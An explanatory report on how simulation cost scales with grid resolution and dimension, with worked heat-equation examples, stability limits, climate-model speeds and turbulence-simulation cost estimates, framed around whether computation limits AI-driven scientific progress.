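# How the cost of simulation grows with resolution and dimension, and whether it limits AI-driven scientific and engineering progress

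## What a numerical simulation computes, and what resolution and dimension mean

A numerical simulation predicts how a physical system behaves by solving the system's equations on a computer. Engineers use simulations to test a wing before anyone builds it, meteorologists to forecast the weather, and chemists to estimate how a molecule will react. A computer cannot store the state of a continuous solid or fluid at every point, so it tracks a finite list of numbers instead. A longer list gives finer detail but requires more computation. How quickly the computation grows affects whether an advanced AI system that knows the laws of physics and thinks very fast could replace experiments with calculation.

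Knowing the laws that govern a system does not guarantee a practical way to compute its behavior. In *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming* (1957), the mathematician Richard Bellman distinguished three senses in which a problem can count as solved: someone has proved that a solution exists, someone has an algorithm that would find it, or someone has a feasible algorithm, which reaches the desired accuracy in a reasonable time. He thought only the last was fully satisfying. His example was a system of 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns. Cramer's rule gives the exact answer as a ratio of determinants, but each determinant written out in full has 100! terms, roughly 10^158, which is too many for any computer to add up. Ordinary elimination, the method taught at school, starts from the same equations and solves them in under a million operations.

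### From an equation to a computation

A copper bar one metre long is insulated along its sides and starts at 20 °C throughout. At time zero the left end jumps to 100 °C and stays there, while the right end stays at 20 °C. How hot is the bar 10 cm from the hot end after 75 seconds?

The law that governs the bar is the heat equation,

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is position along the bar and α is the thermal diffusivity, a property of the metal (about 1 cm² per second for copper, in round numbers). The left side is the rate at which a point warms. The right side measures how sharply the temperature profile bends there. The equation does not fix an answer by itself. As Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, set out, a complete problem also needs an initial condition, here the 20 °C at the start, and boundary conditions, here the temperatures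 at the two ends.

To turn this into arithmetic, the simulation represents the bar by eleven points spaced 10 cm apart, a distance called the grid spacing, h. The end temperatures are known, which leaves nine temperatures to find. Each of the nine is a degree of freedom, meaning a number that the simulation must store and update.

Next, replace the derivatives by differences. For the second derivative at a point, use the temperatures of the point and its two neighbours:

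(left − 2 × own + right) / h²

The bracket equals twice the gap between the neighbours' average and the point itself, so a point cooler than its surroundings warms up, as it should. For the time derivative, use the change in temperature over a short interval, the time step Δt, divided by Δt. Put the two together and the heat equation becomes an update rule:

new = own + F × (left − 2 × own + right), with F = α Δt / h²

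A time step of 25 seconds makes F equal to one quarter. In the first step, the point next to the hot end goes from 20 to 20 + ¼ × (100 − 40 + 20) = 40 °C. Every other point is at the same temperature as its neighbours, so it does not change. After the second step, the three points nearest the hot end are at 50, 25 and 20 °C, and after the third, at 75 seconds, they are at 56.25, 30 and 21.25 °C. Each update takes five additions, subtractions or multiplications, so nine points and three steps take 135 operations. This total, called the operation count, is the usual measure of how much computation a simulation takes.

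This bar is simple enough for the heat equation to have an exact solution, which gives 53.1 °C at the 10 cm mark. The computed 56.25 °C is about three degrees too high. If we halve the spacing to 5 cm and cut the time step by a factor of four to 6.25 seconds, the simulation has 19 unknown temperatures and needs 12 steps to reach 75 seconds. It then gives 53.95 °C, only 0.8 degrees too high. The error falls nearly fourfold, and the operation count rises from 135 to 1,140.

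Chen and Jiang show that the three-point difference differs from the true second derivative by an amount proportional to h², so halving h should quarter the error, as it did here. In general, a method's error is proportional to hᵖ, where p is the method's order of accuracy. The bar's update rule has p = 2 in space but is only first-order in time, with an error proportional to Δt. This is one reason to cut the time step by four when the spacing halves. Another is the time-step limit required for stability, which the next section covers with the cost of refinement. Recktenwald (2004) ran three standard schemes for the heat equation on successively finer grids with smaller time steps, and the errors shrank as predicted.

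However, as Chen and Jiang also note, a method achieves its nominal order only where the true solution is smooth. It falls short of that order at a shock wave in air, where pressure jumps almost discontinuously.

Resolution is how fine a detail the simulation represents. Whether a spacing of 10 cm is fine enough depends on the size of the features it has to capture. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) gives the relative error of a simple second-order difference as about (h/l)², where h is the grid spacing and l is the smallest length over which the solution varies. An error of 1% therefore requires about ten points across the smallest feature. A uniform grid needs about twenty points if that feature spans half the bar, and about ten thousand if it spans a thousandth of the bar. A grid that is fine only around the feature can use fewer.

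### Two meanings of "dimension"

The bar has one physical dimension, a metal plate has two and a solid block has three. With N points along each axis, a grid in d dimensions has N^d points, so at 100 points per axis the bar needs 100 points, the plate 10,000 and the block a million. Time acts as one further axis, with steps in place of points. Ordinary space has only three dimensions, so d is at most 3 for the spatial grid. Making a block's grid ten times finer along each axis multiplies the number of points by 1,000, whatever the block's size. Cost grows as a fixed power of resolution, and the next section works out which power.

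"Dimension" can also mean the number of independent variables on which the unknown function depends, called the state-space dimension. The temperature in a block depends on three coordinates and time, so its state-space dimension is four, and the two meanings give nearly the same number. For other problems, they give very different numbers.

Suppose an engineer wants a control policy for the copper bar's heater instead of a forecast. The policy gives the best heater setting for every state the bar might be in. On the 10 cm grid, that state is nine temperatures, so the unknown policy is a function of nine variables. If each temperature can take ten levels, a table of the policy has 10^9 entries, while the forecast needed nine numbers at a time with the same bar and grid.

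People who argue about simulation often switch between these meanings. A weather model with a billion degrees of freedom does, in a sense, have a billion-dimensional space of possible states. But it follows a single path through that space, and the computation for each step is proportional to the number of degrees of freedom, which is demanding but feasible. Tabulating a function over the whole space would be infeasible. Some scientific problems do involve a function over a space with very many dimensions, including the quantum mechanics of many electrons, and a separate section covers them.

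Bellman encountered the rapid growth with dimension in dynamic programming, the method he founded for choosing the best sequence of decisions. The method requires the value of the best achievable outcome from every possible starting state. *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959) reported that, on the computers of the day, the algorithm was extremely efficient for one state variable and feasible for two, but had trouble with memory from three onward. A table with 100 values for each of three variables has a million entries, which was more than their machines could hold. A million numbers are now easy to store, but even a million times as much memory as that table needs would only be enough for six variables at the same resolution.

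Bellman's name for the difficulty was "the curse of dimensionality". Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, finds the phrase in the preface to a technical report of 1956, and *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020), a review of later work on the subject, places it in the preface to Bellman's book, as a heading for the computational difficulties of optimising over many variables. In this report's sense the curse is the exponential growth in the number of points or samples needed as dimensions are added at fixed accuracy. Counting is enough to show it:

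| Variables | Points at 10 per axis | Points at 20 per axis | Growth when the spacing halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 64 times |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 10^26 | about 1 million times |

Ten points per axis is a crude grid, coarser than the one used for the bar. In three dimensions it has 1,000 points, which a person could work through by hand in a few days. In 20 dimensions it has 10^20 points, and storing one eight-byte number for each would fill 800 million one-terabyte drives. With N points per axis and d variables, the total is N^d. It grows exponentially with d when N is fixed (down a column of the table) and as a power law in N when d is fixed (across a row). Both kinds of growth come from the same formula, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

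Coveney and Succi say the curse of dimensionality is the main reason scientists generally use grids only up to about three dimensions. Beyond that, scientists usually use random sampling.

The count in the table applies only to grids, so some problems with 20 variables may still be within reach of other methods. Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the function as a sum of polynomials and keeping only the coefficients. For five variables, a grid with 100 values per axis needs 10^10 numbers, while polynomials up to degree ten need 3,003. The polynomial method works if the function is smooth enough for such polynomials to fit it, but not if it has sharp local features. Much of the later argument about how much computation algorithms and neural networks can save depends on whether the functions that matter in science have this kind of structure.

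### Three sources of error

A simulation can give a wrong answer because its grid is too coarse, its equations leave something out, or its starting data are wrong. A finer grid reduces only the first kind of error.

The error caused by a coarse grid is usually called discretisation error. In the bar example above, it was 3.1 degrees at a spacing of 10 cm and 0.8 degrees at 5 cm, and finer grids can make it as small as desired, but they require more computation.

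A simulation can also be wrong because its equations are incomplete. The heat equation above has no term for heat lost to the air, so it no longer describes the bar if the insulation is removed. Run for long enough, the simulation predicts that the temperature falls in a straight line from 100 °C to 20 °C, with 60 °C in the middle. A bare copper bar two centimetres thick, in still air at 20 °C, would settle at roughly 45 °C in the middle. Refining the grid can't remove that 15-degree error, because it only solves the wrong equation more accurately. Somebody has to know that a term is missing, add it, and measure how quickly the bar loses heat. In practice, this kind of error can be hard to separate from the first kind. When a grid is too coarse to show some small-scale process, modellers often add a formula for its average effect, called a subgrid model, and a fault in that formula is then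 a fault in the equations.

Wrong data can cause errors just as large. If the bar is insulated again but the thermometer reads five degrees high, the bar really began at 15 °C, and the true temperature at the 10 cm mark after 75 seconds is 50.2 °C. The coarse simulation overshoots this by 6.0 degrees, the finer one by 3.7, and an infinitely fine grid would still overshoot by 2.9. In the bar, this remaining error fades because the starting temperature matters less over time. In the atmosphere, small errors in the starting data grow, and a later section discusses how far ahead it is still possible to predict.

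Computers also round every number they store. Bellman warned that an error in the tenth digit, committed often enough, may eventually overwhelm the answer. Carrying more digits usually keeps the rounding error small. A finer grid does not, because it adds more operations that round their results.

Engineers test for discretisation error by rerunning a simulation on finer and finer grids until the answer stops changing. This is a good test for errors caused by the grid, but it doesn't detect any others. For the insulated bar, the answer would settle at 53.1 °C even if the thermometer reading was wrong.

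## What it costs to refine a grid in space and time

Rerunning a simulation on a finer grid increases both the number of points and the number of time steps. Halving the spacing on the copper bar from 10 cm to 5 cm roughly doubled the points and quadrupled the steps, so the number of operations rose about eightfold. In a solid copper block, the same halving would double the points along each of three axes, so the simulation would need eight times as many points and four times as many steps, or 32 times the computation.

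Halving the grid spacing h in d physical dimensions multiplies the number of grid points by 2^d. The number of time steps also grows, because of a stability rule called the time-step limit, or CFL condition.

### Why the time step has to shrink

The bar's update rule is an explicit method, meaning that each new temperature depends only on old ones. It works only while F, which equals α Δt / h², is at most one half. Suppose an engineer in a hurry keeps the 10 cm grid but takes steps of 100 seconds, which makes F equal to 1. The rule then reduces to

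new = left + right − own

and the point next to the hot end goes from 20 °C to 100, back to 20, and then to 180. After that third step its neighbour stands at −60 °C. In a real bar heated this way, no point could ever leave the range from 20 to 100 °C.

Rearranging the original rule shows what went wrong:

new = (1 − 2F) × own + F × (left + right)

When F is at most one half, the new temperature is a weighted average of three old ones, so it stays within their range. When F is larger, the point's own old temperature has a negative weight, so corrections overshoot. The error that grows fastest is a zigzag in which alternate points are too hot and too cold by the same amount. Each step multiplies the zigzag by 1 − 4F, which is −3 when F is 1. Rounding errors nearly always contain a trace of this zigzag, so even a smooth starting profile would eventually blow up.

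The longest stable step for the bar is therefore h²/(2α), which is 50 seconds at a spacing of 10 cm, 12.5 seconds at 5 cm and 0.005 seconds at 1 mm. In d dimensions the limit is h²/(2dα). It depends on the square of the spacing because heat crosses a cell half as wide in a quarter of the time.

Waves and flowing fluids have a milder limit on the time step. Sound travels through air at about 340 metres per second, so it covers 3.4 km in ten seconds. On a 1 km grid, an explicit method that uses only neighbouring points can carry a signal just one cell per step. A ten-second step would therefore leave out air whose pressure affects the answer, and no choice of formula could make up for that. The step can be at most about h/c, or roughly three seconds here, where h is the grid spacing and c is the speed of the fastest signal. Halving h halves the largest possible step. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs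 and Hans Lewy published this argument in 1928, and the limit is called the CFL condition after their initials.

One small cell or one fast signal can force an entire simulation to take short time steps. On a grid of latitude and longitude lines, the cells narrow towards the poles and force short steps everywhere. SD3, a global weather model from China, avoids this by projecting the six faces of a cube onto the sphere (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *SD3*). Liang, Hu and colleagues also point out that a model fine enough to simulate thunderstorms must calculate vertical accelerations that coarser models leave out. The equations for these accelerations also allow sound waves, which require even shorter steps.

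### What implicit methods trade for longer steps

An implicit method puts the new temperatures on the right-hand side of the rule:

new = own + F × (new left − 2 × new + new right)

Each new temperature now depends on its neighbours' new temperatures, so finding the nine unknowns on the bar means solving nine equations together, but the method is stable for steps of any length. With the same 100-second steps that produced 180 °C, it gives 71.4 °C for the point next to the hot end after 300 seconds, compared with the exact answer of 74.6 °C.

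A stable method can still be inaccurate. A single implicit step of 300 seconds gives a believable 65.3 °C, which is nine degrees too low. An implicit method that is second-order in time can shorten its steps in proportion to h instead of h². If its solver's work also grows only in proportion to the number of points, refining a diffusion problem takes no more work than refining a wave problem. Solvers can easily achieve this in one dimension, but in three dimensions ordinary elimination takes far more work, so the saving depends on better solvers, which a later section covers.

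For waves, an implicit method helps when the fastest ones don't matter to the result. ICON, a German-led model of the whole Earth system, takes 60-second steps in its ocean on a 1.25 km grid. The fastest surface waves in deep water cross a cell of that size in about six seconds, so an explicit method could not take such long steps. ICON instead solves a coupled set of equations spanning the entire ocean surface. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, report that this solver does little arithmetic and spends most of its time exchanging data among processors across the machine. They expect it could become a bottleneck on more processors than they had. A simulation meant to capture the fastest waves would gain much less from an implicit method, because it needs short steps to follow them.

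### Cost exponents

For a fixed region in d dimensions and a fixed stretch of simulated time, the computation explicit methods need grows as the grid spacing h shrinks. It grows as h^-(d+1) for waves and flow and as h^-(d+2) for diffusion, and the powers d + 1 and d + 2 are called cost exponents. Coveney and Succi give both, as well as an exponent of 2d + 1 for systems such as gravitating matter, in which every point acts on every other, so doubling the number of points quadruples the number of pairs. The table shows how much each requirement grows when the spacing halves.

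| Physical dimensions | Memory | Waves and flow | Diffusion, explicit | All pairs interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times | 128 times |

Memory grows only as h^-d because the computer can overwrite old time steps. Making a three-dimensional flow simulation ten times finer takes 1,000 times the memory and 10,000 times the computation. In large simulations, running time often becomes the limit before memory does. ICON's 1.25 km configuration has nearly a trillion degrees of freedom, occupying about 8 terabytes. It fits on about a tenth of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, but Klocke and colleagues used ten times as many processors to make it run 4.5 times faster.

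### How accuracy depends on cost

A finer grid is only useful if it reduces the error enough. Coveney and Succi connect error to cost by writing both in terms of N, the number of points per axis. For a method of order p, the error falls as N^-p, while the cost of a wave or flow problem rises as N^(d+1). Eliminating N gives

error ∝ cost^(−p/(d+1))

For diffusion solved with explicit time steps, d + 1 in the formula becomes d + 2. The formula assumes that the time-stepping error shrinks at least as fast as the grid error.

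In three dimensions, the error of a second-order method scales as the amount of computation to the power −2/4, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation. The same improvement takes 10,000 times the computation with a first-order method and only ten times with a fourth-order method.

Higher-order formulas can greatly reduce computation when the error must be very small. To compute the second derivative of a sine wave to within 0.01%, the three-point difference used for the bar needs about 181 points per wavelength, while a fourth-order formula, which uses five points, needs about 20. Using nine times fewer points along each axis cuts the computation in three dimensions plus time by a factor of about 6,000, before allowing for the extra arithmetic in the longer formula. The reduction is much smaller if a 3% error is acceptable, because the three-point difference then needs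 about ten points per wavelength and the fourth-order formula about five.

These gains depend on a smooth solution. A high-order formula in effect fits a smooth curve through several neighbouring points and takes the slope or bend of that curve. No smooth curve fits across the pressure jump of a shock wave, and the formula produces false ripples on either side. The jump's position is also known only to within about one cell, so the values near it are wrong by an amount comparable to the jump itself, however fine the grid. Refinement only narrows the strip of wrong values, so the average error falls in proportion to h at best, whatever the method's nominal order.

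Sergei Godunov proved in 1959 that a linear scheme can be at most first-order accurate if it never creates false ripples. Modern methods for shocks avoid this limit by changing their formula from place to place, using high order in smooth regions and low order at the shock. Even so, the shock usually limits the average error to first order. On a uniform three-dimensional grid, making that error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times the computation, the same as for a first-order method. Concentrating small cells around the shock takes less computation, as long as the shock fills only a small part of the region.

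### How much resolution more computing buys

If the computation required rises as h^-(d+1), then G times as much computing allows a grid G^(1/(d+1)) times finer with the same method.

With a million times as much computing, a three-dimensional flow simulation can use a grid 31.6 times finer in each spatial dimension and in time, because 31.6 to the fourth power is a million. With a second-order method, its error falls by a factor of 1,000, but it needs about 32,000 times the memory. Some simulations of plasma (electrically charged gas) track the number of particles at every combination of position and velocity, which takes six dimensions plus time. For these, the same increase in computing allows a grid only 7.2 times finer and reduces the error by a factor of about 52. With 20 dimensions plus time, it would not be enough to halve the grid spacing.

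A million-fold increase in computation, which makes the grid 31.6 times finer, is more than enough if today's spacing is 20 times too coarse for the feature that matters. If the spacing is 1,000 times too coarse, the same method needs a trillion-fold increase.

### Weather and climate models

Weather and climate models are a good test of these formulas because scientists have refined them for decades and published their speeds. The atmosphere has three dimensions, so doubling the resolution should take 16 times as much computation. In practice it takes about ten times as much. In *Mmm-k scale climate models*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2022) attributes this to a doubling in each horizontal direction and twice as many time steps, which together make a factor of eight, plus a less than proportionate increase in vertical layers and model complexity. Jiang Qingu, an engineer at the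 China Meteorological Administration, similarly told 郑 (2026), in *极端天气频发，气象预报冲向“5公里分辨率”*, that doubling the horizontal resolution takes eight times the computation, or about 16 times if the number of layers also doubles.

SD3's published speeds show an increase in computing close to the predicted eightfold for each doubling of resolution. Liang and colleagues ran it with 91 layers on a 12 km grid and again on a 1.5 km grid, which has 64 times as many points. They used 64 times as many graphics processors (GPUs) for the finer run, so each GPU had the same number of points to update. With no time-step limit and no overhead, both runs would have gone at the same speed, but the speed fell from 1,492 simulated days per day of computing to 206. The GPU time per simulated day therefore rose about 464 times over three doublings, or 7.7 times per doubling.

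Running the 12 km grid with the short time steps of the 1.5 km grid cut its speed from 1,492 to 245, so the time-step limit alone slows the simulation about sixfold. The slowdown is less than eightfold partly because SD3 nests short steps inside longer ones. The shortest step shrank to about an eighth of its length, from 18.75 seconds to 2.25, but the longest only went from 225 seconds to 90.

NICAM, a Japanese global model, provides a longer record. *A global LES simulation* (Matsugishi, 2023) lists the model's finest grids as 3.5 km in 2007, 0.87 km in 2013 and 0.22 km in 2023. The machines that ran them were rated at 40 trillion, 10 quadrillion and 488 quadrillion operations per second. Computing speed rose about 12,000 times and the grid became 16 times finer. If each doubling of resolution takes ten times as much computing, the formula predicts a grid 17 times finer. The close match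 is partly luck, since the ratings measure the machines' speed, not how much computing each run used.

### Climate runs at kilometre scale

Many climate scientists want a global grid of 1 to 3 km, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly instead of relying on a subgrid model. In 2022, Schmidt estimated that standard climate models would need at least a million times more computing to reach about 1 km. He reasoned that if effective computing capacity kept growing tenfold per decade, such models would not become standard before about 2080. *Exascale Computing and Data Handling* (Govett, Bah and colleagues, 2024) cites a much lower figure, that simulating climate change and its impacts in enough detail could take more than 100 times the performance of the most powerful machines. Schmidt's estimate is for routine climate research, which includes simulating centuries and repeating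 runs many times, while the lower figure is relative to the world's largest computers.

Special efforts have reached this scale much sooner, as Schmidt expected they could. The table gives the speeds of three such models. Its last column applies a rule that Klocke and colleagues use to compare runs. Under this rule, speed falls with the cube of the refinement if the machine and the number of layers stay the same.

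| Model and year | Grid spacing | Simulated days per day | Machine | Speed rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM, 2023 | 3.25 km | 458 | Frontier (US), 32,768 GPUs | 26 |
| ICON, 2025 | 1.25 km | 91.8 | Alps (Switzerland), 8,192 superchips | 91.8 |
| ICON, 2025 | 1.25 km | 145.7 | JUPITER (Germany), 20,480 superchips | 145.7 |
| SD3, 2026 | 1.5 km | 205.7 | Chinese supercomputer, 24,576 GPUs | 119 |

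A superchip combines a GPU with a conventional processor. Liang and colleagues present SD3 as faster than ICON, but it would be somewhat slower at equal grid spacing. ICON also simulates a full ocean and the carbon cycle, whereas SD3 has a simplified ocean. But SD3 ran on GPUs with less than half the memory bandwidth of ICON's, which matters because these models spend much of their time waiting for data.

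At 145.7 simulated days per day, simulating a century takes about 250 days on most of JUPITER. Klocke and colleagues consider that fast enough for studies of years to decades, but say century-long studies become practical at about 3,000 simulated days per day, or 20 times faster. They timed ICON over only three simulated hours, and Liang and colleagues timed SD3 over 24 hours. Runs lasting decades still use coarser grids. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) analyses two 30-year simulations with atmospheric grid spacings of 9 to 10 km. The operators of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, announced plans for runs at 5 km covering 1990 to 2050.

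Forecasters need far less simulated time. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) reports that a conventional physics-based model ran this forecast on a 5 km grid, a speed of at least 240 simulated days per day. Learned weather models, covered in a later section, need much less computation to run a forecast.

The finest global atmospheric simulation so far used the NICAM model with a grid spacing of 220 metres. It covered eight hours of weather on 5 August 2016 and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Owen (2026) explains in *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?* that models with grids of a few kilometres tend to produce "popcorn" rain, which falls in patches that are too small and too intense. 24tv.ua's *Суперкомп'ютер уперше змоделював усю атмосферу Землі з рекордною точністю* reports that this fault almost disappeared at 220 metres.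 The run used nearly a trillion grid points in 78 layers, and as much electricity as a Japanese household uses in 40 years.

But at 440 and 220 metres the model also began to lose the low clouds off the coasts of California and Namibia, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so refining the grid made one important part of the result worse. Schmidt had doubted that kilometre-scale grids would settle how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, because climate models' estimates differ mainly in how they treat the microscopic physics of clouds, which those grids cannot resolve either.

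Finer grids could still help with shallow clouds, which Liang and colleagues say need a spacing of 10 to 100 metres. The NICAM team hopes eventually to reach 10 metres. Simulating the same eight hours of weather at that spacing would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the 220-metre run if the number of layers stayed at 78, and about 230,000 times as much if the layers became thinner in proportion.

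## Turbulent flow, where the physics sets the grid

An engineer simulating the copper bar can use almost any grid spacing and still get a rough answer, because the temperature profile is smooth. Air flowing past an aircraft, by contrast, breaks up into swirls called eddies. Some are metres long, but those close to the skin can be only micrometres across, according to ASCR Discovery (2020), a US Department of Energy publication. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns motion into heat mainly in the smallest eddies. If the grid is too coarse to represent them, the energy cannot leave the simulated flow. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (Lara Benitez, Hegazy and colleagues, 2026) describes how it then builds up in the smallest motions the grid can represent and returns as noise. So the engineer must either resolve the small eddies or add a subgrid model for their effect.

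### The Reynolds number and the smallest eddies

The size of the smallest eddies depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = U L / ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L is its size and ν is the kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density). Flows with a low Reynolds number are smooth, like honey running off a spoon, and flows with a high one are turbulent. Stirring an 8 cm cup of cold tea at 12 cm per second gives a Reynolds number of about 10,000. For an airliner wing that measures 10 metres from front to back, cruising at 250 metres per second, it is about 70 million.

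The largest eddies have a size of about L and a speed of about U. They break up into smaller eddies, which break up in turn, in a process called the cascade. An eddy of size l and speed u loses about u² of energy per kilogram in the time it takes to turn over, l/u, so energy moves down the cascade at a rate of about u³/l. In a steady flow this rate is the same at every size, so it is about U³/L.

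The cascade ends at the size η where the eddy's own Reynolds number, uη/ν, has fallen to about 1 and viscosity damps the motion. There u = ν/η. Putting this into u³/η = U³/L gives η⁴ = ν³L/U³, or

η / L = Re^(−3/4)

A grid with cells of size η therefore needs about Re^(3/4) points along each axis and Re^(9/4) in three dimensions, the count given in a 1993 Physics Today article. The time-step limit allows steps of about η/U, and the flow crosses the region in time L/U, so the number of steps also grows as Re^(3/4). Multiplying points by steps shows that the total computation grows as Re³.

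For the cup of tea, Re^(3/4) is 1,000, so the smallest eddies are 0.08 mm across and the grid needs a billion points. Raising the Reynolds number tenfold takes 178 times as many points and 1,000 times the computation. In two dimensions, as Lara Benitez and colleagues note, the number of points would grow only slightly faster than Re, but real turbulence is three-dimensional.

Resolving every eddy in this way is called direct numerical simulation. It needs no subgrid model, and *Computers and turbulence* (2019) treats its results as essentially equivalent to experiments.

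### What changes near a wall

Air touching an aircraft's skin moves with it, and the flow speed climbs to its full value across a thin boundary layer. This layer is about 12 cm thick at the back edge of the 10-metre wing. Eddies inside it can't be much larger than their distance from the surface, so even the eddies that carry most of the energy are tiny near the skin. The viscous length, the scale at which viscosity dominates, sets their size there. It is about 4.5 micrometres on this wing, so the boundary layer is about 27,000 viscous lengths thick.

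Researchers use the same ratio to measure progress in simulating flow between two parallel plates. The first direct simulation of this flow, in 1987, had a half-height of 180 viscous lengths and used 4 million grid points. In *Thoughts on Very Large Turbulence Simulations*, the Boeing engineer Spalart (2019) estimated that the ratio had since grown 29-fold, to about 5,200. *Computers and turbulence* reports that the computation needed for this flow grows as the 15/4 power of the ratio, so the 29-fold increase took about 300,000 times as much computation. Spalart expected the next hundredfold increase in computing speed to raise the ratio by only another factor of about 3.

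Engineers can avoid much of this computation with large-eddy simulation, which computes the eddies that carry most of the energy and uses a subgrid model for the rest. A wall-resolved version uses smaller cells near the surface to compute the energetic eddies there too. A wall-modelled version instead uses a formula to estimate friction on the skin from the air speed a short distance away, so its grid only has to resolve eddies comparable in size to the whole boundary layer. The University of Maryland's *Grid requirements for wall-stress modeled LES* recommends a spacing along the flow of 5 to 10% of the layer's thickness, or about a centimetre at the back of this wing.

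Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, worked out how the computation each method needs grows with the Reynolds number for a boundary layer on a flat plate. The table gives their exponents, with the Reynolds number based on the plate's length.

| Method | Points grow as | Steps grow as | Total cost grows as | Cost of a tenfold Reynolds number |
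|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | Re^2.05 | Re^0.86 | Re^2.91 | 810 times |
| Large-eddy, wall-resolved | Re^1.86 | Re^0.86 | Re^2.72 | 525 times |
| Large-eddy, wall-modelled | Re^1.00 | Re^0.14 | Re^1.14 | 14 times |

Direct and wall-resolved simulations must both divide the surface into patches a fixed number of viscous lengths wide, and the number of patches grows as Re^1.86. In a wall-resolved simulation, the cells can widen in proportion to their distance from the surface, so the average number of cells above each patch hardly changes with Re. In a direct simulation, they can widen only as the fourth root of that distance, because the simulation must resolve the smallest eddies, which grow more slowly with distance than the energetic ones. The number of cells above each patch then grows as Re^0.20, and the total grows as Re^2.05.

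An earlier estimate, by Haecheon Choi and Parviz Moin in 2012, was much higher. They assumed that cells at the top of the boundary layer were as narrow as those at the surface. The number of cells above each patch then grows in proportion to the layer's thickness in viscous lengths, or as Re^0.79, and the total number of points grows as Re^2.64. With the usual rule for time steps, the amount of computation grows as Re^3.52, so a tenfold increase in Reynolds number requires 3,300 times as much computation instead of 810 times. Yang and Griffin point out that most simulations still use the same spacing along the surface at every height, so they do not get the full reduction.

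The exponent of 1.14 is less certain than the other two because the calculation mixes two assumptions about where on the plate the flow becomes turbulent. In the point count, this happens at a fixed Reynolds number, so the location moves toward the leading edge as the speed rises. In the step count, the location is fixed. Using a fixed location for both counts gives an exponent of 0.43, and using a fixed Reynolds number for both gives 2. The exponent for direct simulation stays close to 3 either way.

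### Trading resolution for a model

Faster computers don't change these exponents. With 1,000 times as much computing, direct simulation can reach a Reynolds number about 11 times as high. For wall-modelled simulation, the increase is about 430 times if the exponent is 1.14, or 32 times if it is 2. Giving up detail near the wall saves more computing as the Reynolds number rises, and the saving eventually exceeds the gain from any fixed increase in hardware.

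However, errors in the subgrid model or wall formula now affect the answer. Reynolds-averaged simulation (RANS), the common method that needs the least computation, calculates only the average flow and models the effect of every turbulent eddy. The amount of computation hardly depends on the Reynolds number, but a finer grid only gives a more accurate solution to the model's equations. In large-eddy simulation, a finer grid also reduces how much of the turbulence has to be modeled.

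Flow past a round cylinder shows how large the model's error can be. Experiments give a drag coefficient, a standard measure of air resistance, of about 1.2. Spalart (2000), in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations*, reports 0.9 from a steady averaged simulation and 1.7 from one that let the average flow vary in time. A hybrid method, which averages the boundary layer but computes large eddies in the wake, gave 1.05 on a coarse grid and 1.32 on a finer one. Each more detailed method took about ten times more computation than the one before. The hybrid was closer to the experiment, but its results on the two grids differed by about a quarter.

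### Direct simulation of a whole airliner

The number of points needed for a very large airliner, with the 10-metre wing described above, can be estimated from the size of its skin and the thickness of its boundary layer:

- A patch 10 viscous lengths wide measures 45 micrometres, so a square metre of skin has about 500 million patches.
- The whole aircraft has about 4,000 square metres of skin, which makes 2 × 10^12 patches.
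- A 12 cm boundary layer filled with 45-micrometre cells has about 2,700 cells above each patch, or 5 × 10^15 in total.

In 2000, Spalart estimated 10^16 points for the same patch area and Reynolds number. The fuselage's boundary layer is thicker than the wing's, which explains some of the difference.

Yang and Griffin's formula gives a time step of about 35 nanoseconds for this wing. Spalart assumed that the aircraft must travel six wingspans before the results are useful. For an 80-metre span, that is 480 metres, or about two seconds of flight, which takes 54 million steps to simulate. Spalart's figure was about 50 million.

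With 10^16 points, the simulation makes about 5 × 10^23 point updates. If each update takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, and a supercomputer sustains 10^17 useful operations per second (a tenth of an exaflop), simulating the two seconds takes about 160 years. Storing five numbers per point takes 400 petabytes, but Frontier, one of the largest supercomputers, has less than 10 petabytes of memory.

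A grid whose spacing widens away from the skin would need far fewer points. Yang and Griffin's formula for a flat plate, applied to the same area of skin, gives about 10^14 points, which would cut the running time to under two years. The largest direct simulation of turbulence so far had 35 trillion points, about a third as many, and ran on Frontier (Lifeboat Foundation, *Supercomputer simulations test turbulence theories at record 35 trillion grid points*, 2026). (A record rocket-exhaust simulation, covered in a later section, used more points but did not resolve every eddy.) But a flat plate has no flaps, engines or separated wake, all of which need extra points, and irregular grids usually run less efficiently. Two years is therefore probably too low, and it would cover only one flight condition.

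Published estimates also vary widely. Slides by Spalart (2012) list 10^20 points for a Boeing wing. Filling this wing's boundary layer with that many points would make each cell about one micrometre across, much smaller than the viscous length, so 10^20 looks too high for this case.

### What aircraft designers use instead

Spalart's 2000 paper compared the main options for simulating turbulent flow around a complete aircraft or car. The dates are when each would first be possible as a demonstration, assuming computing power grew fivefold every five years. Routine use in industry would come later.

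| Method | Points | Time steps | First possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged (RANS), steady | 10 million | 1,000 | 1990 |
| Hybrid | 100 million | 10,000 | 2000 |
| Large-eddy, wall-modelled | 300 billion | 5 million | 2045 |
| Direct | 10^16 | 50 million | 2080 |

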